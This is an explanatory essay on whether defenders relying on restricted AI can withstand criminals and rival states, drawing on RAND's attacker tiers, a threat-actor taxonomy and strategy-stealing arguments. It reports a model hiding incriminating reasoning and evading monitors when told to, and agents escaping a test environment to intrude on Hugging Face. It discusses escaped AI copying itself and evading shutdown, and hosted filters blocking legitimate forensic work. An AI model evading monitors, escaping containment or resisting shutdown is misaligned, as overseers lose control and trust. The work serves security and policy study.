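# Whether restricted AI can defend against small attackers and against rival powers

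## The question and the terms it needs

Restricted AI is an AI system whose developer or operator deliberately limits the tasks it accepts, the actions it may take without human approval, or its autonomy and resources. These limits are meant to let people use the system without having to trust it completely. By late 2026 governments were using such systems for part of their defense. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation among the bodies that use or have access to the company's security models. A restricted defender is a state, company or institution whose defense relies on restricted AI.

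The opponents of restricted AI may accept no limits. A criminal can download a model, strip out its safeguards and run it on rented computers, and a foreign government can train its own model. Both then have unrestricted AI, meaning AI whose limits were removed or never imposed. The question is whether defenders using restricted AI can hold off such opponents. The answer may well differ between a criminal gang and a state that has frontier models, which are those at or near the best capability that exists at the time.

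### Three kinds of limit

The most visible limit is refusal. Developers usually train the model to decline certain requests and add filters that screen what users send. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that separate the effects of the two. Daybreak is the company's program for giving vetted security workers fuller access to its models. In August 2026, OpenAI tested several models on advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits (code that turns software flaws into a way in). GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. The same model completed 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, the access tier that removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered only to approved customers of the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals on these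 requests therefore came from training. The test was OpenAI's own, and attackers would also want to make these requests.

A second kind of limit is approval before action, in which the system proposes a step and a person or an automated check decides whether it goes ahead. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode that evaluates any action needing elevated permissions before it runs and can block destructive ones. For riskier work, OpenAI advises adding human oversight. Contracts can place the same kind of limit on states by leaving high-stakes decisions to people. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreements with the US Defense Department rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions".

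An operator can also limit an agent's autonomy and resources. One way is to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to live systems or the open internet. The operator can also list the machines the agent may touch and cap its time, money or computing power. The agent may work quite freely within these limits, so the restriction depends on the sandbox keeping it contained.

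GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how a developer applies these limits to a very capable model. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity on its internal scale of dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version reviewed code and wrote patches but declined to produce working exploit demonstrations. Two days before the release, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the full capability.

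Two months later the arrangement was still in place, with different models. On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra trained for authorized vulnerability research, to selected Daybreak Red customers, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports the company's claim that the variant beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", which implies that Astra was still refusing some. On November 17 OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for Astra's successor. The new model may differ in exactly which requests it refuses.

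### Why developers accept limits, and what they cost

Developers limit their systems partly because some users want to do harm, and partly because they doubt the systems themselves. A model whose goals nobody can verify may still do useful work, provided it cannot do much damage if those goals turn out to be bad. Current methods of verification are weak. The machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) takes his statement as a starting point. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

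Astra illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI judged it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably followed its instructions and stayed within its authorized scope. The company also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, which it said takes significant computing power.

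The handicap is the effectiveness that a defender loses because its AI is restricted, and it includes more than lost computing power. The clearest recorded case comes from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried frontier models hosted by commercial providers. The work required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company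 Z.ai, ran it on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment. The incident is therefore an argument for limits, because agents went where nobody had authorized them to go, as well as an example of the harm they can do to defenders. Ng (2026) concluded in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that excessive guardrails had hobbled the defense and that open models make defense easier. Hugging Face was more careful, stating that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. That seems right, because the filters failed when they could not recognize a legitimate user, and vetting can reduce that problem. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, with the filters off, for uses including incident response. Even with vetting, some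 security researchers still complained in November that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using stripped-down open models, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a TechCrunch report.

The size of the handicap depends on the job. A model's refusal to write exploits matters little to a team that only reviews and patches code, but it greatly hinders one that must prove a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Removing refusals does not improve performance on every task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber was worse than the ordinary Sol at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Approval steps cause delays, and if the attacking software works through the weekend, waiting until Monday for an official to return could harm the defense more than any other limit.

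### Two kinds of opponent

A small attacker is an individual, terrorist cell or criminal group without a state's money, staff or computing power. In 2016 three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of badly secured cameras and home routers and directed their traffic at chosen targets. One of them posted the code online. Within weeks someone used it against Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and for much of a day many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. Mirai did not involve AI, but it is relevant here because a few people built it and nobody could take it back once it was public.

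A rival power is a state that can build or run AI close to the best in existence and has comparable military and intelligence resources. The United States and China are each other's obvious rival power today. Zhang notes that by December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model that matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on many well-known reasoning benchmarks. Researchers sort the range of actors between Mirai's creators and a great power into finer tiers.

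The two cases differ most plainly in the resource lead, the ratio of the defender's money, staff, computing power and model quality to the attacker's. The US government had a lead of many thousands to one over the creators of the Mirai botnet. Its lead over China is somewhere near one to one, larger in some respects and smaller in others.

### Open-weight models, uplift and the offense-defense balance

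Small attackers cannot train a frontier model, but they can download a good open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of such a model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Users can switch off the filters, retrain the model until it stops refusing, or teach it new harmful skills. The developer cannot see any of this or withdraw the model after release. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that put the best open-weight models six months to a year behind the best closed ones. By July 2026 Ng, an advocate of open models, thought they had almost caught up. Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did.

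Safeguards can be lost through adversarial distillation as well as through publication. In adversarial distillation, someone collects a restricted model's answers without permission and trains a second model on them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the second model can pick up the abilities without the refusals. Even harmless answers about coding and defense may teach it skills that carry over to attack.

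Whether any of this matters depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves an actor's chance of doing something compared with the tools the actor already had. Researchers can measure it in a trial by giving one group of people the model and a comparable group only ordinary tools, then comparing how many in each group succeed. Choosing the ordinary tools is difficult. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Other open-weight models that people could already download scored about the same, according to Zhang. The new model might add a good deal to what a novice could do with a search engine, but very little to what the novice could do with those other models. A test score also doesn't measure uplift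 directly, since a person still has to do the work.

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. According to an old argument in computer security, attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while the defender must close them all. Zhang adds that defenders do not yet trust AI tools enough to use them fully in the systems most likely to be attacked, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for offense, at least in the short term. The opposing argument is that wide access to good models lets more people find and repair flaws.

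If offsetting one dollar of attack takes *k* dollars of defense, and restrictions reduce the defender's effectiveness by a fraction *h*, the defender needs a resource lead of at least *k*/(1 − *h*). With invented values of *k* = 10 and *h* = 0.5, the required lead is 20. A government outspends a criminal gang by far more than 20 to 1, so it can defend against the gang despite the restrictions. If AI makes each of the gang's dollars five times as effective, the required lead rises to 100, which the government probably still has. Against a rival with equal resources, the defender's lead is only 1. Even if attack and defense are evenly balanced (*k* = 1), the same restrictions require a lead of 2, so the defender falls short.

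Under the formula, defense depends on each side's total resources, so doubling the defender's budget halves the harm. This describes fraud or ransomware reasonably well, but it poorly describes an attack that needs to succeed only once.

### What counts as enough

People who disagree about whether restricted AI is enough often have different standards in mind. The weakest standard is that the defense prevents catastrophe, such as mass death or the lasting collapse of essential services. A more demanding standard is that ordinary losses stay tolerable. Societies live with some card fraud and could live with some AI-assisted fraud, though they will differ on how much. The third standard concerns a state's strategic position relative to a rival, including its ability to keep secrets, to bargain, and to deter or win a war. A state can fall behind its rival on this standard even while becoming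 safer in absolute terms.

A defense can therefore prevent catastrophe but fail to preserve the state's strategic position. A state might use AI to find and patch flaws in its power grid, with an engineer approving every change, and forbid AI to plan intelligence operations. Even if no attack brings the grid down for ten years, the state could end up weaker than a rival with equally good AI and no such rules, which spends those years reading the state's diplomatic traffic, copying its weapons designs and fielding new equipment sooner. Conversely, a state may stay comfortably ahead of its rival and still lose a city to a terrorist cell.

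The Hugging Face incident raises the question of strategic position in a small way. The company contained the intrusion and found no tampering with its public models, but it used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, for the forensic work because the hosted models it tried first had declined. Ng quotes the technology investor David Sacks as saying that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle only makes the country less competitive. This one incident gives that argument little support, since GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines and Z.ai had no way to recall it.

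There are three competing views of what restricted AI can do. The first is that a defender with restricted AI can still beat small attackers because it has far more resources, but that it has no such lead over a rival power. The second is that a single small attacker with the right weapon can cause disaster, however large the defender's lead. The third is that rival powers are easier to restrain than small attackers, because a state has territory, leaders and interests that an opponent can threaten.

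## How attackers are sorted by capability

Attackers range from small groups, like the three people who wrote Mirai, to great powers, and a defender has to know which kind it faces before it can judge whether its protection is enough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organization RAND, set out a scale that Zhang and Google DeepMind have since drawn on. To learn what it would take to stop someone from stealing the parameters of a frontier model, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used the answers to grade both attackers and defenses.

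### Five tiers of operation

RAND assigns operational capacity (OC) tiers to individual operations rather than to the organizations behind them. An intelligence agency may break into one company with little effort, using tools it already has, and spend years getting into another, so the two operations would belong to different tiers. Each tier has an upper limit on the people, skill, time and money behind a single operation, and on the infrastructure or access its organizers start with. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of AI research techniques.

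| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; good groups on minor targets |
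| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus a state's legal cover and power to intercept communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
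| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, plus state powers | The handful of operations the most capable states care about most |

The budget grows a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, and again between OC4 and OC5. These figures understate what states can do. A state reuses software flaws and infrastructure it has already paid for, so another attack costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND therefore warns against judging a system safe because breaking into it would cost, say, $500,000 from scratch. The strongest states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

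The definitions compare each operation to a team of a certain size and skill, so one person directing capable AI agents could count as OC3.

### Matching defenses to the tiers

RAND pairs the tiers with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation. To assign protections to levels, the researchers listed 38 ways of getting a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the building. Experts then scored how feasible each method was for each tier, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security. The researchers placed each protection at the lowest level whose matching tier scored above 1 for the method it guards against. Eight methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for higher tiers, so a company that fears only criminals does not need to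 defend against them. The experts also used their judgment to adjust the resulting lists, partly so that a single failure would not expose everything.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 covers what most competent companies already do, such as using multifactor authentication and updating software regularly. At SL2, the company also keeps the weights only on servers, not staff laptops, and pays outsiders to test its defenses. SL3 adds a program against insider threats and cuts the number of people who can touch the weights. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the security team needs experience with intelligence agencies. SL5 requires a network with no connection to the outside world. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

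In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore more dependable for small attackers than for a rival power.

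The security levels apply to model weights, and a hospital or a power grid would need a different list of protections. The attacker tiers carry over more easily, but they measure the effort behind an attack, and an attack on a careless defender can succeed with very little effort. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

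### Six attributes instead of one ladder

On RAND's scale, each tier includes everything the lower tiers can do, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. The simplification is evident in OC3, which groups a team of ten hackers with a disgruntled senior researcher. They have little in common except that guarding against either one costs a company about the same. The protections against them overlap only partly, so SL3 has to include both sets.

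Zhang separates the qualities that the ladder combines. His taxonomy has six attributes, each with its own tiers:

- **Technical sophistication** means skill with AI, and not with hacking or chemistry. It runs from writing prompts in an ordinary chatbot, through running one's own model and building automated workflows around it, to retraining the model's weights and inventing new methods.
- **Prior domain knowledge** is what the attacker already knows about the relevant field, such as microbiology or network intrusion. The higher tiers require tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot simply write down.
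- **Organizational capacity** starts with one to four people who do every job themselves and ends with institutions of 100 or more whose knowledge survives when members leave.
- **Operational infrastructure** is what the attacker can use now. The tiers move from public resources to borrowed ones, such as a university laboratory, then to purpose-built facilities of the attacker's own and finally to large-scale ones.
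- **Financial capacity** is what the attacker could still buy, in five bands from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time horizon** runs from under a day to more than six months, including preparation.

Zhang based the last two, money and time, on records of real attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. For time, he used 272 American terrorism cases, a fifth of which took no more than ten days to plan. He also used the security company Mandiant's figure for how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices, which was a median of 14 days in 2025. He concedes that planning time and time inside a network differ, so the bands are rough. Attackers can now also spend money on computation for AI. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI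 systems succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they had a larger computation budget.

The attributes matter because attackers with similar overall strength can need quite different help. One attacker might be a virologist with $500 and a laboratory key, and another a group of 30 people with $1 million and no laboratory experience. A single scale can only rank one above the other or rank them equally. A model that refuses to explain laboratory technique would hinder the group but barely affect the virologist. Freezing a bank account would cripple the group, but the virologist hardly needs one. Restricting access to the laboratory may be the best way to stop the virologist.

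Zhang works through two attacker profiles of his own. One is a radicalized microbiology graduate who acts alone over several months and has access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a gang of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million, who know little about their targets and want a payoff within a week. To test how dangerous a model would be in the graduate's hands, he would give it planning tasks and pair it with trained biologists. For the gang, he would test whether the model can supply the missing knowledge about targets over several sessions. His coding is not entirely mechanical, since he describes the graduate as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots yet assigns him to the tier for people who run their own models.

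The six attributes also fail to distinguish among the most capable attackers. The highest financial tier begins at $10 million, so it includes both great powers and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose sarin program cost about $69 million in today's money. RAND's ladder separates a $10 million operation from a $1 billion one, which makes it more useful for comparing states, though Zhang's attributes are better for small attackers.

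### Which attackers developers have in mind

AI companies also need such descriptions, because they promise to add safeguards when a model becomes useful to dangerous people. They make these promises in frontier safety policies, where they specify which capabilities would trigger which protections. Zhang read the policies of twelve developers as they stood on April 21, 2026, and copied out every description of an attacker who might use a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

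The most specific description of an attacker came from Magic, a company that builds coding models. Its 2024 policy considered a gifted computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing power who tries to break critical infrastructure. Amazon mentioned someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and Microsoft distinguished people with a general science education from those with a PhD in the field. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly, reasoning that the actors who would gain the most help with CBRN weapons were unlikely to pose an OC3-level threat of stealing its models. Many of the other descriptions were only labels, such as "high-skilled actors" or "terrorists". Anthropic described several kinds of CBRN attacker but no hackers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either field.

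A label like "well-resourced" could mean $1 million (OC3) or $1 billion (OC5). Two companies could both report that a model gives little help to a moderately skilled attacker, even though they tested quite different people. Zhang compares this to ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where six agencies each chose their own measures and the correlation between their scores fell as low as 0.38. Vague language is also common in the rest of these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its policy promises.

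Major developers of open-weight models are largely missing from Zhang's survey. He names DeepSeek and MiniMax as companies that have mostly not said publicly which attackers they worry about, though they may have considered it privately. Their silence matters more because they cannot correct a bad guess about attackers after they release a model. Small attackers who want a model without limits will choose from what such companies release.

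OpenAI has changed its policies since the survey. On May 28, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for hacking and CBRN weapons. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, which Zhang had read, as the foundation, but in August it was preparing a new version of that too, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

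The break-in at Hugging Face had made that revision more urgent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI responded in the meantime with closer monitoring, more alignment research and tighter limits on what its AI systems can reach. These measures all concern how OpenAI's own models behave. Neither RAND's tiers nor Zhang's attributes have an obvious place for an attack that no person ordered.

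### What the tiers leave out

The largest omission from both scales is which models an attacker can get, though Zhang's first attribute covers what the attacker can do with one. A developer can cut off an attacker who uses a hosted model, but not one who uses an open-weight model. Open-weight models usually lag somewhat behind the best closed ones. An attacker who steals a frontier model avoids that lag, and the developer can't cut off their access.

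Stealing a model is also cheap compared with training one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For someone who already has the weights, it put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). By 2024, at least one model among the best of its time had already leaked irreversibly. Finally, an attacker may have its own frontier model, but few besides states and very large companies can pay for one.

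The tiers also give little indication of how many attackers there are. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If *n* attackers each try once, independently, with probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In a hypothetical case where 200 amateurs each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since one patch may defeat all 200 and one overlooked flaw may let them all in. Still, a defense that would almost certainly stop any particular amateur may not stop all of them, and open-weight models may increase the number who try.

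These classifications also leave out intent almost entirely. Zhang deliberately describes attackers without identity or affiliation. RAND's scores account for whether an attacker would accept a method's cost and risk, but only for stealing weights. An allied intelligence service may be capable of OC5 operations and still pose little danger. Two gangs with the same skills and budget pose very different dangers if one wants a ransom and the other wants people to die, because the first has a reason to leave its victims able to pay.

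### Four attackers on both scales

Sorting attackers by model access as well as capacity is more useful, so the table rates four attackers on both. RAND's definitions cover the ransomware group and the intelligence agency almost by name, but they do not assign North Korean units to a tier. The table's OC4 rating for those units is an inference from their state backing and from an allegation, which RAND repeats, that the regime spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. The model access entries are also inferences, based on what each attacker could plausibly download, steal or build.

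| Attacker | Capacity | Models within reach | Defense it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone user of an open-weight model | OC1, or OC2 with real skill | A downloaded model with its safeguards stripped out | SL1 to SL2: quick patching and multifactor authentication; outside computing, control of dangerous materials |
| Ransomware group | OC3 | The same downloaded models, retrained and run on rented machines; hosted accounts until the provider closes them | SL3: independent layers of defense, few people with access, checks on insiders; tested backups |
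| North Korean hacking unit | Probably OC4 | Downloaded models on a larger scale; a frontier model if it can steal one | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving, vetting of job applicants, staff who know how states attack |
| Rival power's intelligence agency | OC4 routinely, OC5 for its top priorities | Its own country's frontier models | SL4 in general and SL5 for the most valuable secrets, with government help; defensive AI of comparable quality |

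A lone user and a ransomware group may be running the same model file. The group is more dangerous because it has people to retrain the model, money to run it for longer and infrastructure to use what it produces. Closing one hosted account would have little effect on either.

The North Korean unit has far more people and money than the ransomware group, but it has no frontier model unless it steals one. If it copied the weights of a leading American model, it would have a rival power's AI without paying for the training. Whether that happens depends on how well AI companies guard their weights. A company at SL3 can expect to keep out the ransomware group but should not expect to keep out the North Korean unit.

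A government or large company can usually obtain a better model than any of the first three attackers has. Restrictions can cancel that advantage on particular tasks, as they did for Hugging Face's investigators. Against the intelligence agency, the defender may not have a better model even without restrictions.

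## The view that a resource lead beats small attackers but not a rival power

People who hold this view accept a sizable handicap against criminals and terrorists because a large resource lead makes up for it, but they doubt they could overcome the same handicap against another great power.

### Splitting the majority into copies of the attacker

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) gave the argument a general form. He imagined a world in which AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. He reasoned that people could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future if, for every strategy the AI might use, an equally large group of people could use a similar one. The 99% could then split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. Nothing would favor the AI over any one group, so each of the hundred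 parties should end up with about 1% of the influence. "Stealing" is a game theory term for using a strategy that the other player could have used, and it does not require spying.

Christiano took the conclusion from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her game, each player chooses an action and then receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

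Suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, and knows the strategy of the players outside it. It can form *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and have each group independently play the opponents' strategy. By symmetry, every group expects the same share of the prize as the opponents, so the opponents can expect at most 1/*k* and the coalition at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. For example, with *k* = 100, the coalition forms 99 groups and can expect at least 99% of the prize.

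Taylor also considered the worry that a small group can keep secrets from a large one more easily than the reverse. Her proof still holds if this is true, because each of the groups only has to coordinate internally and is no larger than the opposing side.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the two sides approach equality. Because *k* must be a whole number, a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players is guaranteed only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that this bound cannot be improved, since in some games a coalition of that size cannot get more than half. A state with almost twice its rival's resources might therefore have no guaranteed advantage. With equal resources, it can guarantee itself at most half, and only if it can do everything the rival can.

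Taylor's game is an imperfect model of defense because her players all compete for the same prize, whereas a government facing a terrorist cell wants to stop the cell's attack, not launch a similar one. Christiano thought this difference put the majority in a better position, because it can prevent a minority from doing something harmful without having to match it. For example, a government can arrest a hacker, who has no similar power over the government.

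The requirement that the shares add up to 1 is harder to meet, because real attackers can destroy what they are competing for. Christiano described eleven ways strategy stealing could fail, and several involve destruction. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to wreck everything unless it received half, and a majority that cares about the world could not credibly make the same threat. AI systems that do not depend on living things might threaten people with an engineered plague. Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption is not really true but is close enough to plan around. Others think such exceptions are enough to reject it, since a small attacker may need to succeed only once.

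### What restrictions do to the premise

Christiano put AI alignment first on his list of failures. If developers can build highly capable AI but cannot make it pursue their goals, they cannot use it to match an opponent whose goals the AI happens to serve. Restricted AI partly avoids this problem, but the defender can no longer copy strategies that require the actions it has ruled out. Each of the 99 groups is then weaker than the attacker, and Taylor's proof no longer applies because it requires them to be equal.

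The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a related objection in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano hoped to build corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its users and takes guidance from their preferences. Dai replied that users make mistakes an ideal strategist would not, and that an AI which respects those mistakes will do worse than one which ignores them. For example, a user may fail to understand a complex strategy that an opponent's AI is using, and an AI that defers to that user may then be unable to use the same strategy.

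Christiano answered that Dai had read "preferences" too narrowly. The user might give an instruction as broad as gathering influence that would be useful later, and the AI could work out how. The AI would not need to observe the opponent's strategy, because it could search for good strategies the same way the opponent's AI does. If the user thought the resources others were gathering would prove more valuable, the AI would gather those too.

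Dai was not persuaded, and the exchange did not settle the question. He compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. He might know that the program was taking better positions, but his only reply would be to hand every move to a program of his own that played only to win.

Christiano's answer is less convincing for restricted AI than for the aligned AI he had in mind, because it assumes a freedom that an agent lacks if it may touch only listed machines or needs an official to approve each step. When a criminal gets in with a stolen password, the official only has to understand why the account should be closed. But a rival power's AI might pursue a plan over several years in which no single step looks alarming, and an official who must understand the countermove before approving it may approve it too late. Dai's objection therefore only slightly weakens the claim that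 a resource lead beats small attackers, and it gives a reason to believe that the lead does not beat a rival power.

### Why rogue users and escaped systems start behind

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made the resource argument in 2024 about AI systems that escape their developers, copy themselves and try to survive. He did not find them a compelling threat because they would have to operate at the fringes of society and fight off constant attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improved their own models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would have to deceive the police and everyone they did business with. Making more copies could let them do more work but would also make them easier to detect.

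Ngo made an exception for superintelligent systems, which he thought could do all this. For systems of roughly human ability, he worried more about the millions of copies that people would deploy on purpose, including on sensitive work. He compared fearing escaped AI to fearing North Korea's weapons program while the United States and China raced each other to invent something worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would be a real problem, but a much smaller one, and it would fall further behind as the leaders advanced.

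Most of this applies to people who misuse a model as well as to a model that escapes. A gang running an open-weight model on rented machines also has to hide, launder its money and do without the best hardware. But it gets model improvements free whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model, so Ngo's point about keeping pace is weaker for gangs than for escaped systems.

Other participants disputed how easily anyone could suppress such systems. One said that escaped AI might hire people to buy chips in shops, set up sham startups to order more, and house the chips in ordinary offices or with hosting companies that ask few questions. Dozens or hundreds of separate cells might survive a concerted effort to remove them, as some insurgent groups and hacker networks have. The same participant granted that the cells would probably have far less computing power than a well-funded legitimate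 company. This is compatible with Ngo's position, because a resource lead may keep a threat small without ever removing it.

Two further replies are more troubling for a restricted defender. First, a system that is good at hacking might steal the companies' progress instead of matching it. Second, full defense might require measures that law-abiding organizations would refuse to take, such as releasing large numbers of their own agents to compete for the same resources, by crime if necessary. A defender's scruples are also a handicap, and in that case the limits on its AI would be only one result of them.

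There is also an economic reason to expect a rich defender to beat attackers who want money. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who chooses how much effort is worthwhile as the defender spends more. At first the attacker spends more too, in an arms race. Past a certain level of defense, the likely gains no longer justify keeping up, so the attacker cuts back and eventually stops. A gang reaches that point early because it can look for an easier victim. The result does not extend to attackers who act regardless of expense, and a rival power may never reach the point of giving up.

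### A contest with a handicap

A simple contest with invented numbers illustrates how differently the same handicap affects the two cases. The numbers are not estimates of anyone's real chances. Each side's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths.

Let the attacker's strength be 1 and the defender's resource lead be *L*. With a handicap of *h*, the defender keeps a share *s* = 1 − *h* of its effectiveness, so its strength is *sL*. Its chance of winning is then

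*p* = *sL* / (*sL* + 1).

A defender that keeps half its effectiveness wins 99.8% of the time with a resource lead of 1,000 to 1, 83% of the time with a lead of 10 to 1, and 33% of the time at parity. The two sides are evenly matched when the lead is 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of its effectiveness the defender keeps. That lead is 2 to 1 for a defender that keeps half its effectiveness and 10 to 1 for one that keeps a tenth.

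Restrictions reduce a defender's chance of winning far more at parity than when it has a large lead. With a lead of 1,000 to 1, an unrestricted defender would win 99.9% of the time, and losing half its effectiveness would lower that by a tenth of a percentage point. At parity, the same loss would lower its chance by 17 points. Even a defender that kept 1% of its effectiveness would win 91% of contests with the 1,000-to-1 lead. So even a large error in estimating the handicap matters much less to someone worried only about small attackers than to someone worried about a rival power.

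Some contests reward strength more steeply than others. Raising both strengths to a power *m* before comparing them represents this difference. The table gives the chance of winning for a defender that keeps half its effectiveness.

| Resource lead | Luck counts for more (*m* = 0.5) | Simple contest (*m* = 1) | Strengths squared (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 95.7% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
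| 100 to 1 | 87.6% | 98.0% | 99.96% |
| 10 to 1 | 69.1% | 83.3% | 96.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Parity | 41.4% | 33.3% | 20% |

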